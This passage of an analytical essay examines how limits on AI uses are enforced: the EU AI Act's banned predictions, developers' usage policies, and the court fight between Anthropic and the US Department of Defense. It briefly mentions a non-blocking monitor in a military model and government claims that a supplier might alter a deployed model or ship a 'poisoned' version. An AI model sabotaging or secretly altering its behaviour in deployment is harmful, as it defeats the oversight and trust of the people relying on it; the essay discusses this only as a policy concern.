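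Enforcement would depend on records of where data and models came from. An insurer that copied a detector and hid its origin would be hard to catch. Ruschemeier told heise online that datasets are much harder to regulate than models, because models need a certain infrastructure and can't suddenly appear all over the world. That is true of the largest models, but a detector that does one job could be small enough to run on an ordinary office computer. She also accepts that lawmakers can't restrict all anonymised data, because they must justify each restriction by a risk of harm.

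### Models without a single purpose

The proposal is hard to apply to general-purpose models. A chatbot learns from text that millions of people wrote for their own reasons. No single purpose covers a film review, a bread recipe and a post in a bereavement forum, so under the strict definition nobody could lawfully train a chatbot on all three. If "answering questions" counted as a purpose, the training might be allowed, but a recruiter would also be allowed to ask the chatbot whether an applicant sounds depressed.

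Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose regulating powerful general models mainly through registration and hosted access, with the developer responsible for admitting only suitable users and uses. They would also require large companies to prove where their training data came from. But knowing the origin of the data does not narrow what the finished model can do, and hosted access leaves enforcement to the developer.

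When a model can do almost anything, listing its forbidden uses is more practical than listing its permitted ones. EU law lists forbidden uses, as do developers' terms of service.

### Predictions that the EU bans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly sets duties for high-risk systems, but Article 5 bans some practices. Three of the bans cover kinds of prediction.

| Banned prediction | Limiting words | What the ban leaves out |
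|---|---|---|
| The risk that a person will commit a crime | "based solely on" profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
| A person's emotions | "workplace and education institutions" | Systems used for medical or safety reasons |
| Race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, from biometric data | "categorise individually" | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and some police uses |

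Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticised the draft Act for exempting many open-source models. The final text keeps an exemption, but open-source models are still subject to these bans.

The word "solely" narrows the first ban. A tool that predicts crime only from someone's age, address and debts is illegal, but one that also uses objective facts about that person's involvement in a crime may be legal, although it then counts as high-risk. COMPAS, the American risk score in the Loomis case, draws on criminal history as well as personal traits, so a European supplier of a similar tool could argue that the ban doesn't apply.

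In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the bans, though these don't bind the courts. It considers forecasts about places to be outside the ban on crime prediction in principle, because they don't assess a particular person. Police may therefore use software that scores districts by their past crime rates. If the software uses a district's score to rate a person who lives there, the ban can apply because the software is assessing an individual. Since the ban depends on whether the output assesses an individual, it doesn't address the harms that a forecast about a place can do to everyone on a street.

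The Act's ban on emotion recognition would cover using the depression detector in a job interview. The Commission counts recruitment as part of the workplace and reads the medical exception narrowly, so an employer can't rely on it to look for depression or burnout among staff. But the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. If the recruiter types up the interview and asks a chatbot whether the applicant seems depressed, the ban doesn't apply, though the stricter duties for hiring software may. The Commission also reads the ban as allowing a call centre to track anger in its customers but not in its employees.

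The third ban's list of traits leaves out sex, age and health. The ban therefore covers software that uses faces to sort passers-by by religion, but not software that sorts them into men and women.

Companies that break these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies, which weakens the crime-prediction ban because police forces are the most likely users of such tools.

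The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the rules on fines on 2 August, so by December 2026 regulators had been able to issue fines for only sixteen months. If cases under the bans take as long as the purpose limitation cases did, even a breach discovered on the first day might not have led to a fine yet. The number of fines so far is therefore a poor measure of whether the bans work.

Detecting violations is likely to be the harder problem. An applicant on the phone can't tell whether software is analysing the call. The Act lets anyone complain to a national authority, but employees who have seen the software running are best placed to do so.

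### What developers forbid, and what they can see

An acceptable use policy is the part of a developer's terms that lists what users may not do with a model. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Kevin Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. The developers alone decided what was acceptable, and they rarely disclosed how they enforced their rules.

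Some developers have since disclosed more, mostly as selected cases. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024. One user it banned had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would use travel bookings and police records to warn of journeys by Uyghurs. The ban couldn't stop anyone from building the system with another model. OpenAI's reports also don't show how many breaches it missed.

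OpenAI could catch that user because the requests passed through its servers. A developer that hosts its model can scan requests, block an answer or suspend an account, but one that publishes the weights can do none of this. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on Llama, a model whose weights Meta had published. Meta's policy prohibited military use, and the company called the use unauthorised, but the researchers already had a copy of the model. Within days Meta loosened its rule, announcing that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

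A model can also run inside a customer's network. The customer then controls the computers, and the developer may be unable to see what happens on them, even if it never publishes the weights. Anthropic supplied Claude to the American military under roughly this arrangement.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested a usage policy against an unusually powerful customer. This account relies mainly on the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

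Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy for these agencies allowed much that the commercial one didn't, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin found that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't read the department's requests. A monitor in the military version of Claude recorded a risk score for each request, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

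In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he said that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address". This was the main point of disagreement. If the law already forbids abusive surveillance, the extra clause barely limits the military further, but if it doesn't, "all lawful uses" would permit the surveillance Anthropic wanted to rule out.

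On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

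The government argued that a private company shouldn't hold a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. If so, the military could have had to wait for a supplier's answer during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy, but requiring the military to call for an exception does look much like a veto. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, adds that a supplier able to withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

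That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but a weaker reason to punish Anthropic. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. The evidence indicated that Anthropic couldn't reach a deployed model at all, and the government then argued instead that a future version might be "poisoned". It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The government planned to appeal, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

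Anthropic had brought a second case because the department had also excluded it under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld that exclusion by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

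At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority stressed that the model was unpredictable. One of them, Gregory Katsas, said "it might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This worry is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier's models. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in that it had written down its limits and kept to them.

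On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Lin's ruling was still in effect in late September, so the government couldn't enforce the wider ban, though it could exclude Anthropic from some defence procurement under one law.

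Anthropic and the department fought over whether the limits should exist, not whether the department had broken them. Anthropic would have had no way of knowing if the department had. The limits survived in Anthropic's terms only because the company was willing to lose the customer, and Hegseth had told it that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Lin accepted evidence that reinstating the government's measures would cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, a loss few suppliers could bear to defend two clauses.

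### Who can notice a breach, and who can act

| Instrument | Who could notice a breach | Who could impose a consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation for models (a proposal) | The authority or the public, if someone traces a product back to a registered model | The authority, with penalties still to be defined |
| AI Act bans | Employees, people who learn that a system assessed them, and regulators who inspect it | National regulators, through fines |
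| Usage policy, model on the developer's servers | The developer | The developer, by blocking requests or closing accounts |
| Usage policy, model inside a customer's network | The customer and its own overseers | The developer, by withholding the next model or suing |
| Usage policy, published weights | Almost nobody, unless users reveal what they did | The developer, by suing users it can identify |

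Of the parties in the table, only the developer of a hosted model routinely sees how people use it, so the developer can act within minutes, while a regulator might take years. The developer also has the most to lose by offending a large customer. A regulator doesn't depend on that customer's money, but it usually has to wait for a complaint.

Legal bans and suppliers' terms of use can support each other. In its guidelines, the Commission expects suppliers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards and prohibit the banned practices in their terms of use. A company that uses a hosted model to recognize its staff's emotions could then lose its account long before a regulator opened an investigation.

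The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so its limits don't apply when armies and intelligence services use such systems. If one runs on a closed network, enforcing a limit on surveillance depends on the agency's staff and on the inspectors, legislators and judges who have the power to demand the agency's records.
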